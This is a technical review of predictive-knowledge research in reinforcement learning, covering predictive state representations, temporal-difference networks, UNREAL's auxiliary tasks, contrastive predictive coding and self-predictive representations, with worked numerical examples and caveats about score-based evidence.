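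All the right-hand sides use the old values. Just after a reset, the four predictions are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.625. After one float, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.625, where the last value is 0.25 − 0 + 0.375. The constant 0.25 comes from a fifth test, "float and observe 0", which always succeeds.

The same method works for any system with a finite number $n$ of hidden states. Each test has a probability of success from each hidden state, which gives a list of $n$ numbers. At most $n$ of these lists can be linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. An agent that is unsure of the hidden state averages every list with the same weights, so the weighted sums also hold for its predictions. Littman and colleagues therefore proved that the number of tests never needs to exceed the number of states in the smallest hidden-state model. The agent loses nothing by dropping the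 hidden state, because if two histories give the same prediction for every test, no future experiment could distinguish them.

The predictions describe only the present situation. The dynamics are in the update rule, so a probe that recovered $q_0$ to $q_3$ from a network's activations would not have recovered the dynamics. The proof also constructs the tests from a known hidden-state model. Littman and colleagues could only speculate about how an agent would find good tests from experience.

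### Temporal-difference networks

In *Temporal-Difference Networks*, first presented in 2004, Sutton and Tanner (2015) showed one way to learn such predictions. Each node in their network makes one prediction, and its target can be another node's prediction at the next step. If node 1 predicts whether a sensor will read 1 at the next step, and node 2 predicts node 1's output at the next step, node 2 is predicting the sensor two steps ahead. The links that define these targets form what they call the question network, and the weights that compute the predictions form the answer network.

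They tested the idea on a row of seven positions with a sensor that reads 1 only at the two ends. The network's 30 nodes predicted the sensor reading after every sequence of up to four left and right moves. After repeated training on 50 steps of experience, 17% of the network's predictions were wrong, compared with 53% for a method that learned only from complete sequences. In a harder version, the agent could see only the end sensor, and the network used its own previous predictions as inputs. Its errors approached zero over 250,000 steps, so it had learned a predictive state. It did not completely solve some other problems with hidden states.

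Two years later, *Temporal Abstraction in Temporal-difference Networks* (Sutton, Rafols and Koop, 2006) replaced single actions with options. An option is a policy with a stopping rule, so these predictions are close to GVFs. Horde used similar predictive questions, but its features were designed by engineers rather than built from predictions. The theorem about sufficient tests therefore doesn't apply to Horde, and even thousands of predictions about a robot's sensors could leave out something that matters.

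### Low error for the wrong reasons

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) accept accuracy as the counterpart of truth and ask what could justify a prediction. A predictor that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right, so one accurate prediction is weak evidence of knowledge. Averaging accuracy over more cases helps, but the result depends on which cases one includes, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world determines the right set.

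One experiment compared two predictions of a robotic arm's elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. Both answered the same question with the same learning algorithm but used different features. One prediction began to rise before the arm moved, while the other just followed the current angle but had the lower error.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A touch sensor reads 0 for 50 steps, then 1 for 50 steps, and then returns to 0. A predictor that always guesses the current reading will repeat is wrong by 1 twice, for a total error of 2. Another predictor anticipates both changes but is always off by 0.15, for a total error of 15 over the 100 steps. If the errors are squared, the totals are 2 and 2.25. The first predictor has the lower error on both measures, even though it never predicts a collision before it happens.

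*What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) shows the same problem spreading to other predictions. An agent in a square pen in the game Minecraft learned to predict whether it could touch a wall by reaching out. One version used features from the camera image. The other used a single constant feature, so it could only drift up while the agent was touching something and down afterwards. The constant version had the lower error on a standard running estimate. Kearney and colleagues then trained "touch left" and "touch right" predictions on top of each version. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the predictions built on the constant version signalled a wall on the right before the turn, and one on the left even as the agent turned away from it. Their error estimates were only slightly worse than those of the good predictions built on the camera version.

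This is a serious problem for an agent that has to check its own knowledge, but less of one for Sutton and colleagues' definition of accuracy. The running estimate measured the projected Bellman error, which ignores whatever the features can't express, and a single constant feature can express almost nothing. Comparing the predictions with the real positions of the walls immediately showed which ones were bad. A defender of the definition can therefore say that the constant version was inaccurate and that the estimate failed to detect it. The robot-arm result is harder to dismiss, because its error was calculated from what the arm actually did.

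Kearney and colleagues suggest looking at the learning process as well as the error. Their algorithm gives each weight its own step size, which shrinks as the weight settles. Large weights with small step sizes suggest that the features are relevant to the prediction. This measure separated good predictions from bad ones in the Minecraft test, but one of the two versions was deliberately impaired, so they were easy to tell apart.

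### Objects, the past and mathematics

In *Making Meaning*, Kearney and Oxton (2019) argue that a GVF can't represent the fact that the wall the robot has just hit is the same one it hit 100 steps ago. The GVF's estimate blends all past experience of similar situations into one expectation, with no record of the separate occasions. They borrow the philosopher Charles Peirce's idea that meaning requires applying a general notion to a particular case, as when someone sees smoke and concludes that *this* fire is a campfire and not a forest fire. They think models that connect many predictions might overcome this limitation.

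Ring's forecasts are a partial reply. A robot could tell the kitchen from the living room by predicting which rooms it can reach from each. This works unless the two rooms give identical results on every possible test, in which case the robot has no basis for counting them as two.

Facts about the past raise a similar difficulty. In the float-and-reset system, the predictions just after a reset are the same whether the agent has reset the system twice or two thousand times. The number of earlier resets is a fact, but a predictive state excludes it by design because it has no bearing on the future. Ring appeals to the pragmatist William James, who held that useful distinctions must have practical consequences. On this view, a claim about ancient Rome is a prediction about what one would find in ruins and documents. This reply is reasonable for an agent that only needs to act well, but it is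 much weaker as an account of what the claim means, because an event still happened even if every trace of it is gone.

Mathematical knowledge is the hardest to express as predictions. "17 × 23 = 391" could be a prediction about what a calculator will display, but a broken calculator would not make the statement false. And no finite set of observations could confirm that there are infinitely many primes. Ring says only that forecasts might eventually represent mathematical and historical facts, and doesn't construct an example of either. The claim that *all* knowledge is prediction is therefore unproven, but it is far more plausible that predictions can express much of what a robot needs to know about its surroundings.

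### Who chooses the questions

People chose what to predict in all of this work. Sutton and Tanner fixed the question network, and Ring calls the choice of forecasts an open problem. Kearney and Pilarski note that engineers also specified the predictions in practical systems for bionic limbs and laser welding. When designers choose every question, the agent learns the answers but does not decide which facts about the world are worth knowing.

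Sutton's current proposal, OaK ("options and knowledge"), is meant to remove that dependence. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns a world model and plans with it, and whose components all keep learning. Sutton's abstract for a May 2026 lecture, posted by MIT CSAIL, lists five steps that the agent repeats: it creates a new feature, sets itself the subproblem of achieving that feature, learns to solve the subproblem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with the model. A robot might form a feature for bright light, learn to drive to a lamp, and then learn where it ends up and how much power the drive uses.

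The emphasis has shifted since Horde. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes Sutton as saying that the knowledge is in the transition model and that "knowledge is a belief about options". This is still a predictive theory, because a model of an option can be written as a set of GVFs that share the option's policy and stopping rule, each with a different feature as its terminal reward. But the predictions now have a definite use in planning, and they fit together into a model, much as Kearney and Oxton recommended. OaK also learns a separate step size for every weight, and Kearney and colleagues proposed using learned step sizes to judge predictions.

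In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations will always be imperfect and it must keep relearning them. His former student Khurram Javed adds that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves, because they can correct the errors. If that is right, a designer can't list all the useful questions in advance.

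OaK answers the objection about who chooses the questions only if the agent can find good features, because each feature determines a subproblem and the predictions that follow from it. According to The Tech, generating new features from existing ones is one of the unsolved problems. Sutton also told the MIT audience that there are no large-scale examples of OaK yet, mainly because neural networks can't learn continually without forgetting old skills or losing the ability to learn new ones.

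## Score comparisons: UNREAL and random prediction tasks

Each of Horde's demons had its own weights on fixed features. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent that learns hundreds of GVFs about the pixels on its screen. Unlike in Horde, the errors in these predictions train the same hidden layers that the agent uses to choose its actions. Jaderberg and colleagues judged UNREAL by its game scores, as most later studies of auxiliary tasks have done with their agents.

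### The agent underneath

UNREAL adds three losses to A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an agent trained only on reward. In an actor-critic agent, a policy head and a value head learn together. Two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and one fully connected layer reduce an 84-by-84 colour image to 256 numbers. A recurrent network with 256 memory cells combines these numbers with the last action and reward. The policy and value heads are each a single linear layer on the recurrent network's output.

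The agent updates its weights every 20 steps. For each step, it adds the rewards that followed to the discounted value estimate for the last state it reached. If this return is 3 and the value head had predicted 2, the action did better than expected, so the update makes that action more likely and moves the value estimate towards 3. Thirty-two copies of the agent play in parallel and share their weights.

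In a maze with few rewards, most returns are close to zero, and so are most of the errors. The encoder then has very little to learn from, which is the problem the extra losses are meant to solve.

### Pixel control, reward prediction and value replay

For pixel control, Jaderberg and colleagues crop the image to its central 80 by 80 pixels and divide it into a 20-by-20 grid of 4-by-4-pixel cells. A cell's cumulant is the average absolute change in its pixels since the previous frame. For each cell and each action, an extra head estimates the discounted total change in the cell if the agent took that action and then acted only to change that cell as much as possible. With Labyrinth's 17 actions, that makes 6,800 estimates per step. Each cell has the equivalent of one of Horde's control demons, but all 400 share the encoder and the recurrent memory.

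Suppose the agent turns left and the edge of a doorway enters a cell, changing its pixels by 0.2 on average. The head's highest estimate for that cell in the next frame is 1.0. With a discount of 0.9, the target for turning left is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.1. If the head had estimated 0.8 for turning left, the error of 0.3 passes back into the shared layers. UNREAL uses the same calculation over several steps. The learning is off-policy, so the agent never has to spend time trying to change the pixels in one part of its screen.

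The reward-prediction head receives three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. It uses the convolutional layers but bypasses the recurrent memory. Its training examples come from a replay buffer of the agent's latest 2,000 steps, sampled so that half of them lead up to a reward, however rare rewards are. This skewed sampling would distort a value estimate, but it does no harm here because the agent uses the reward predictor only to shape its features.

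Value replay trains the ordinary value head again on stored sequences, without rebalancing them. Echchahed and Castro reserve the term "auxiliary task" for predictions made by a head with its own parameters, so by their definition value replay is more training on the main task.

The full loss is

$$L_{\text{UNREAL}} = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_{c} L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}},$$

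where $c$ runs over the cells of the grid. Value replay and reward prediction each have a weight of 1. The weight on pixel control varied between runs, from 0.01 to 0.1 in Labyrinth. Of the three additions, only pixel control has a target other than reward, so improvements from the other two are not evidence that an agent benefits from predicting anything else.

### Labyrinth and Atari

Labyrinth is a set of first-person 3D games. Its 13 levels include collecting fruit, finding a goal in a fixed maze, exploring a maze that is new in every episode, and playing laser tag. On a scale where an expert human scores 100%, UNREAL raised the mean score from A3C's 54% to 87%, and the median from 45% to 92%. Only the median more than doubled, although Jaderberg and colleagues say the mean did. UNREAL also needed about a tenth as many steps, on average, to reach A3C's best score. In one maze with a moving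 goal, it was 18 times faster.

These figures average the three best runs at each point in training, chosen from a search over learning rates and other settings. The selection doesn't seem to have favoured UNREAL, because each of the three additions also improved the results across the whole range of settings. A bigger caveat is that the comparison measures speed in game steps, and UNREAL does more training per step than A3C. A3C uses each step once, while UNREAL also trains on stored experience, which accounts for part of its speedup.

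On 57 Atari games, UNREAL had a mean score of 880% of human performance and a median of 250%. The mean is much higher than the median because UNREAL scored extremely well on a few games. Researchers who later built on UNREAL were less impressed by its results on Atari than by those on Labyrinth. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) call the improvement on Atari "only marginal" in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*. Newer agents, including some whose training rule and predictions were learned, have since surpassed all of these scores.

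### Controlling, predicting or reconstructing the image

Jaderberg and colleagues also compared pixel control with simpler ways of learning from pixels on three maze levels, after retuning the settings for each method. Learning to control pixel changes gave the best results, followed by predicting the next change and then reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C with no extra loss.

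"Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks" suggests that reconstruction may focus training too much on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. Labyrinth's walls often shimmer and pulse, which adds more irrelevant detail to reconstruct. The result also fits a rule of thumb from Nasir and colleagues that auxiliary tasks help most when the target matters for the main task and can't be read directly from the current observation. Reconstruction doesn't meet the second condition because its target is the current observation.

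It is harder to tell why pixel control scored better than prediction, because the two losses differ in more than one way. The prediction loss covered only the next frame, while pixel control estimates the long-run total of pixel changes under a policy trained to cause them. Either difference could explain the better scores.

Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, varied the policy and kept the cumulants and time horizons the same. They trained a network only on GVFs, froze it, and then trained a second network to do the main task using the frozen features. The GVFs were about one of four policies:

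- choosing actions uniformly at random
- repeating the previous action 90% of the time
- following the main task's policy
- acting greedily to maximise each cumulant

The environments were small: a weak car that must climb a hill, a two-link arm that must swing upwards, and two grid worlds. When the cumulant was the change in the observation, as in pixel control, the greedy policy helped most in almost every case. When the cumulant was the observation itself, the choice of policy made little difference in two environments, and the random policy was best in the grid world with a locked door. Predictions about the main task's policy were often among the least useful. In one case, the swinging arm with change as the cumulant, they led to worse learning than no pre-training.

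In this experiment, though, the agent also followed the target policy while it learned the predictions. A policy that tries to change what the agent sees takes it to many places, while one that already does the task well may keep to one route. The greedy predictions may have helped because they were more useful to learn or because the agent collected better data while learning them. The pre-trained agents also had hundreds more episodes of experience than the baseline.

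### Random questions

Zheng and colleagues generated the prediction questions at random instead of designing them. For Atari, they divided the screen into 16 patches and applied the same random linear function to each. Each feature is the absolute change in one patch's result between consecutive frames.

The predictions are arranged in layers, and those in the first layer are discounted sums of single features under the agent's current policy. Every deeper prediction is tied to one action, and its target is a random feature at the next step plus a random prediction from the previous layer. The result is a temporal-difference network like those Sutton and Tanner introduced, but with random links. A typical prediction might be how much certain patches will change in total if the agent moves left, fires, moves right and then follows its current policy. With eight of these deeper layers and 16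 predictions per action in each, a game with 18 actions has 2,320 predictions, including those in the first layer.

As in Horde, the agent can learn these predictions from fragments of behaviour, so it never has to perform a whole sequence of actions.

A small experiment shows why conditioning predictions on actions helps. An agent moved at random around a 7-by-7 room with a reward in the top row, and the network had to estimate the value of each cell. Only prediction errors trained the encoder. The only feature to predict was "touch", which was 1 when a wall blocked the agent's move. The discounted sum of touches under the random policy is the same for cells that mirror each other, so learning to predict it did not train the encoder to distinguish the top row from the bottom one, and the value estimates were poor.

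Predictions about sequences of moves remove this ambiguity. Three moves west produce three touches from the first column, two from the second, one from the third and none from the other four. Three moves east distinguish the last three columns in the same way, and only the middle column produces no touches in either direction. Three moves are therefore just long enough to identify every column and, by the same reasoning, every row. In the experiment, the value estimates became as accurate as those of a network trained on reward only when the predicted sequences reached three moves.

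The input was a picture of the room from above, so it already contained the agent's position. Value estimates were still poor with an untrained encoder. The prediction loss put the position into a form that the value head could use.

### Training the representation without reward gradients

In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues put a stop-gradient between the encoder and the policy and value heads, so that only the random predictions trained the encoder. Over 49 Atari games, this agent outscored A2C, a close relative of A3C that learned all its layers from reward. On 12 levels of DeepMind Lab (formerly Labyrinth), it matched A2C's final score. When pixel control was the only loss training the encoder, the agent did not beat A2C on Atari. When the reward-based and auxiliary losses both trained the encoder, the random predictions matched or beat pixel control and the other hand-designed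 tasks.

In tests on six Atari games, again with reward gradients stopped, predictions only one step deep did worst in every game, and removing the link to actions consistently lowered scores. Thousands of plain discounted sums did better than expected, matching the full set of random predictions in two games and beating it in one.

Among the score comparisons, this result is the best evidence that prediction alone can build features good enough to act on. But reward still influenced the encoder indirectly, by training the policy whose actions determined what the encoder saw. Reward also trained a layer of 512 units between the encoder and the outputs, which could recombine the encoder's features. The result also doesn't show that prediction is necessary, since A2C learned useful features from reward.

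### Questions chosen by their usefulness

Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, had the agent learn its own questions. A second network, the question network, takes the next few observations as input and outputs the cumulants that the agent has to predict. In the Atari experiments it also outputs their discount factors. Training proceeds in two loops:

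1. The agent makes ten ordinary updates, using its reward loss and the errors in its predictions.
2. The method adds up the reward loss over those ten updates and works backwards through all of them to find how different cumulants would have lowered it. It then changes the question network in that direction.

This second gradient is called a meta-gradient because it passes through the learning process itself. In a grid world where the agent had to collect two objects in order, computing it through an inner loop of only one or two updates produced useless policies, and 25 updates gave better results than 50.

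Veeriah and colleagues also tested agents whose encoders received no reward gradient. With the discovered questions, these agents learned optimal policies in two simple environments and, in three Atari games, policies comparable with those of IMPALA, a strong actor-critic agent of the time. With reward prediction, pixel control or random questions, they learned almost nothing in those Atari games. The agent trained directly on reward still learned faster than any of them.

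Here too, the representation depends indirectly on reward even when reward gradients do not reach the encoder, because reward determined which questions the encoder was trained to answer. If a probe found a room's layout in such an encoder, the encoder would have learned it from the prediction loss, but only because predicting it had helped the agent earn reward.

Differences between the two sets of questions may explain why random questions failed for Veeriah and colleagues but worked for Zheng and colleagues. Veeriah and colleagues used 128 discounted sums, all about the agent's current policy, while Zheng and colleagues used far more predictions, most of them about particular actions. Links to actions can't be the whole explanation, because the plain sums did well in the six-game test. The number of questions and the use of changes between frames probably mattered too.

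When Veeriah and colleagues trained the encoder with gradients from both the reinforcement-learning loss and the auxiliary loss, no auxiliary task beat plain IMPALA on every one of the 57 Atari games. Among the ten games where pixel control helped most, the discovered questions produced large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two.

Later work extended the search from the questions to the whole learning algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) learned a rule that determines both what an agent predicts and how it uses the predictions. An alternative to value functions emerged during training. Its successor, DiscoRL, is described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Each agent outputs extra predictions that initially have no meaning, and a shared network, trained on the experience of many agents, defines the loss for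 these predictions. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including games that were not used to discover it. *GREMLIN* (2026) uses a smaller version of the same procedure, in which agents in generated games learn a vector of 600 such predictions.

DiscoRL's predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the agent's policy would soon be. This information is useful for learning to earn reward, but it doesn't describe how the environment works.

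### Why a higher score doesn't show more knowledge

In DeepMind's announcement of UNREAL, *Reinforcement learning with unsupervised auxiliary tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and Czarnecki (2016) wrote that pixel control emphasises learning "how your actions affect what you will see". This reasonably describes the loss, since an agent can't estimate how much each action will change a patch of the screen without some information about the action's effects. But Jaderberg and colleagues never probed UNREAL's hidden layers. They measured scores, learning speed and sensitivity to settings, all of which can improve for other reasons. According to *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021), most papers that introduced auxiliary tasks had likewise shown that the tasks worked and left the reasons to future work.

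An auxiliary loss may instead help by keeping the network able to learn. Suppose an agent has not yet found any reward, and its value head predicts 1 in one room and 0.5 in another. With no rewards, every target is 0.99 times the next prediction, so both values drift towards zero, and the features can shrink with them. If the features become nearly the same everywhere, the network will struggle to connect the first reward with the place where the agent found it. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* calls this representation collapse. Adding GVFs with random cumulants keeps the targets away from zero, and in that paper it improved scores in games with rare rewards, most of all in Montezuma's Revenge.

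Predicting random cumulants still teaches the network something about which observations follow others. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) tested a loss that doesn't teach this. They added ten heads to an agent's network and trained each to reproduce, at 100 times the size, the output it had given for the same image before any training. These targets depend only on the current image and the network's random starting weights, so a network could match them perfectly without learning anything about the game.

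Across 57 Atari games, the random prediction loss still improved the overall scores of Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, with the largest gains in games where Rainbow fell short of human players. With the loss, a simpler agent that had never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge began to score. To test whether the random features themselves were useful, Lyle and colleagues supplied a fixed set of them directly to the last layer, but this didn't help. They concluded that the loss works by changing how the whole network learns. The loss also slowed learning in some games, such as Asteroids, and a wider network reduced that harm.

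This doesn't show that UNREAL's gains came from the same mechanism, but collapse is most likely when rewards are rare, as they are in many Labyrinth levels. Other evidence also suggests that the information in the target is not all that matters. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the navigation agents of Mirowski and colleagues did better when they predicted depth than when they received it as an input.

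Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring both knowledge and performance. They trained 150 representations in a maze, with eight different auxiliary tasks or none. They then froze the representations and tested how quickly new agents could use them to reach 173 goals. They also measured each representation's "dynamics awareness", which is high when a state's activations are closer to those of its successor than to those of a random state. If the average distance is 4 to a successor and 10 to a random state, the measure is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

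In networks with standard units, learning the values of five extra goals as an auxiliary task raised dynamics awareness and improved performance on new goals. In networks whose units produce sparse activations, the same task lowered both. The type of unit affected performance more than any auxiliary task did. Reward prediction, one of UNREAL's three additions, was generally not useful, and neither was reconstruction.

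Dynamics awareness is a weak test of knowledge. Neighbouring cells have similar coordinates, so a network that stored only the agent's position would do well on it. Even so, the representations that performed best on new goals had medium to high dynamics awareness rather than the highest, so ranking representations by score would not have put them in order of dynamics awareness.

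## Score comparisons: contrastive and self-predictive losses

UNREAL's extra predictions were about pixels and rewards. An image can contain thousands of bits of information, while the fact that matters, such as which room the agent is in, may take only a few. A network that has to predict pixels therefore uses much of its capacity on irrelevant detail. Two later kinds of auxiliary loss avoid this by working with hidden representations. A contrastive loss trains a network to tell the true future observation from wrong ones, and a self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own future hidden representation. Researchers judged both mainly by scores, as they had UNREAL.

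### Contrastive predictive coding

The best-known contrastive loss for sequences is contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each observation $x_t$ into a vector $z_t$.
2. A recurrent network combines the vectors so far into a context $c_t$.
3. For each number of steps ahead, $k$, a separate matrix $W_k$ turns the context into a prediction of the future vector $z_{t+k}$.
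4. The network compares this prediction with $N$ candidates. One is the true observation at time $t+k$, and the other $N-1$, called negatives, come from elsewhere in the data.

A candidate $x$ with encoding $z$ gets the score $f_k(x, c_t) = \exp(z^\top W_k c_t)$, which is high when the encoding matches the prediction. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$L_N = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f_k(x_{t+k}, c_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k(x_j, c_t)}\right].$$

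Suppose there are 8 candidates, and the true observation scores 11 while each of the other seven scores 1. The network gives the true observation a probability of 11/18 = 0.61, so the loss is −ln 0.61, or about 0.5 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

The loss is lowest when each candidate's score is proportional to $p(x \mid c_t)/p(x)$, its probability given the context divided by its overall probability. If frames showing a red door make up 1% of all frames but 20% of frames ten steps after the current context, such a frame has a ratio of 20. The network can learn to score frames this way without predicting their pixels.

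InfoNCE also gives a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much the context reduces uncertainty about the future observation:

$$I(x_{t+k}; c_t) \ge \log N - L_N.$$

The derivation substitutes the ideal ratios into the loss. A negative's ratio averages 1, so the negatives together contribute about $N-1$, an approximation that improves as $N$ grows. With 8 candidates and a loss of 0.5 nats, the bound is log 8 − 0.5 = 2.08 − 0.5 = 1.58 nats. If the network guesses at random, the loss is log 8 and the bound is zero. With 8 candidates, even a perfect network can't raise the bound above 2.08 nats, however much information the context contains.

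Van den Oord and colleagues tested what the features encode by training linear probes on speech. The probes identified which of 41 speech sounds was spoken with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for one trained on the labels. Accuracy depended on how far ahead the network predicted, and fell to 28.5%, barely better than the untrained network, when it predicted only two steps, or 20 milliseconds. Neighbouring moments of sound are so alike that a network can predict the next one without learning much about speech.

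Van den Oord and colleagues added CPC to A2C, an agent trained only on reward, and tested it on five DeepMind Lab levels. The agent predicted up to 30 steps ahead. After a billion frames, the loss clearly improved performance on four levels and made no difference on the fifth, a laser-tag game. They suspect that laser tag requires only quick reactions and no memory. They measured these agents' learning speed and scores, so the speech probes are more direct evidence of what the loss puts into a representation.

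CPC's predictions also describe only what usually follows under the agent's current policy. Variants such as those in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) and *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) add the agent's future actions as an input.

### Self-predictive representations

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, dropped the negatives and predicted the representation directly. Their method, SPR, adds a loss to Rainbow, an agent that learns the value of each action. The encoder turns the current image into a representation $z_t$. A small transition model $h$ then takes this representation and the action the agent took, and predicts the next representation. It feeds its own output back in to look further ahead:

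$$\hat z_{t+k+1} = h(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}), \qquad \hat z_t = z_t.$$

SPR does this for five steps. The targets come from a second network, the target encoder, applied to the images that the agent really saw. No gradient reaches the target encoder. Instead, its weights follow those of the main encoder:

$$\theta_{\text{target}} \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_{\text{target}} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{main}}.$$

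With $\tau = 0.99$, a weight of 1 in the target encoder moves to 1.01 if the corresponding weight in the main encoder is 2. Small extra layers project the prediction and target into a smaller space, and the loss is the negative cosine similarity between the projected vectors, summed over the five steps. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so a prediction of (3, 4) has a similarity of 1 to a target of (6, 8) and 24/25 = 0.96 to a target of (4, 3).

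SPR can also use image augmentation, which shifts each image by up to four pixels and slightly changes its brightness. These changes are random and independent for each image, so the encoder has to predict a representation that they don't affect. With augmentation, $\tau = 0$ worked best. At this setting, the target encoder is a current copy of the main encoder, with a stop-gradient applied to its output.

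An encoder that gave every image the same output would make the prediction task trivial. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that the reward loss helps to prevent this, because minimizing it requires features that differ between states. The stop-gradient also matters, since removing it lowered the median score with augmentation from 0.415 to 0.278. Replacing cosine similarity with squared distance gave a score of 0.040, hardly better than random play.

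These scores are from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets 100,000 steps per game, or just under two hours of play. On its scale, 0 is random play and 1 is an expert human. Schwarzer and colleagues also ran Rainbow with the same settings but without the SPR loss, which separates the effect of the loss from that of augmentation:

| Agent | Median, no augmentation | Median, augmentation | Mean, no augmentation | Mean, augmentation |
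|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 0.204 | 0.346 | 0.240 | 0.480 |
| Rainbow with SPR loss | 0.307 | 0.415 | 0.463 | 0.704 |

The loss helped in both cases, and so did augmentation. The best earlier median was 0.268, from DrQ, which uses augmentation but no auxiliary loss. SPR improved on it by 0.147, of which 0.078 came from a stronger base agent and 0.069 from the prediction loss.

Predicting several steps ahead was important. The median score was 0.301 when the agent predicted only one step ahead, and 0.271 when it only matched augmented images without predicting future steps. Both medians are below that of Rainbow with augmentation alone, although the corresponding means, 0.570 and 0.507, are above Rainbow's mean. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determine the median, so small differences between medians don't mean much.

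They also tested contrastive losses in the same code, with the same augmentation. None improved much on Rainbow. The highest mean was 0.506, for a version that predicted five steps ahead using the agent's actions, but its median was only 0.172. The comparison is fair for small amounts of data. It doesn't contradict the results of van den Oord and colleagues, who trained for a billion frames on 3D levels where memory matters.

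### What each loss can leave out

A contrastive loss trains a representation to keep whatever distinguishes the true future from the negatives. Suppose each episode takes place in a maze with its own wall colour, and all the negatives come from other episodes. The network can pick out the true frame by colour alone. The loss then falls almost to zero and the bound on mutual information approaches its maximum, even if the representation contains nothing about the agent's position. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows how its environment works.

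The speech experiments show the same problem on a smaller scale. When all the negatives came from other recordings of the same speaker, the probe identified 64.6% of speech sounds. When they came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, accuracy fell to 57.3%, probably because the network could often rule out a negative by the speaker's voice.

With a self-predictive loss, the encoder can leave out almost anything. If it drops the agent's position, the target loses it too, so the prediction gets no harder. The loss also penalizes encoding details the network can't predict. This is useful if a wall flickers at random, but an enemy that appears in random places is just as unpredictable. The agent may need to see the enemy, so the reward loss has to keep it in the representation. A contrastive loss puts less pressure on the encoder to drop the enemy, because encoding an unpredictable detail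 mostly just fails to lower the loss.

Neither the contrastive loss nor the self-predictive loss guarantees that a probe could recover the dynamics. SPR's transition model takes actions as input, but it only has to be accurate about features the encoder has kept.

### Image augmentation without prediction

Image augmentation is the most serious alternative explanation for many of the reported gains. CURL, a popular contrastive method, trains an encoder to match two random crops of the same image and to distinguish them from crops of other images. RAD later trained an agent on randomly cropped or shifted images with no auxiliary loss. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, RAD's results suggest that most of CURL's benefit came from the cropping. DrQ also averages an action's estimated value over two altered copies of the image. RAD and DrQ teach the agent that a small shift in the image doesn't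 change an action's value, which is helpful but doesn't teach it what happens next.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tested the objection by adding a range of self-supervised losses to the same agent on six simulated control tasks, with 100,000 steps and ten runs each. Of 19 versions with such a loss, 11 failed to improve on the same agent with augmentation alone, and a few did worse than the agent without augmentation. None beat DrQ. An evolutionary search over weighted combinations of losses produced one that did marginally better than RAD but still worse than DrQ.

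On a real robot arm that had to reach a target, the agent learned nothing useful without augmentation, but with augmentation alone it outperformed both CURL and a combination of losses found by the search.

On seven Atari games, by contrast, augmentation lowered overall scores, and the only loss that clearly helped was image reconstruction, which had hurt final scores in Jaderberg and colleagues' mazes. Schwarzer and colleagues had found that augmentation raised Rainbow's Atari scores substantially, but they used different image changes and more games. In a separate test on one control task, Li and colleagues found that scores rose and then fell as random cropping got stronger, so the effect of augmentation can depend on how it is done.

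The study is a good reason to distrust any gain reported without an augmentation-only control. It is weaker evidence against SPR, because its forward-prediction losses predicted only the next state. In SPR's own ablations, one-step prediction also failed to beat augmentation alone on median score, and a clear advantage appeared only when the agent was trained to predict several steps ahead.

### Letting a search choose the loss

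People designed all of these losses by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) instead describes an evolutionary search over $7.5 \times 10^{20}$ possible losses. Each candidate takes a short sequence of states, actions and rewards, and uses one subset of it, the source, to predict another, the target. The encoder represents the states in both. At each stage, the search trained agents with 100 candidate losses, kept the best quarter, and modified those to produce the next 100. It used up to 16,000 GPU hours on each of three image-based control tasks.

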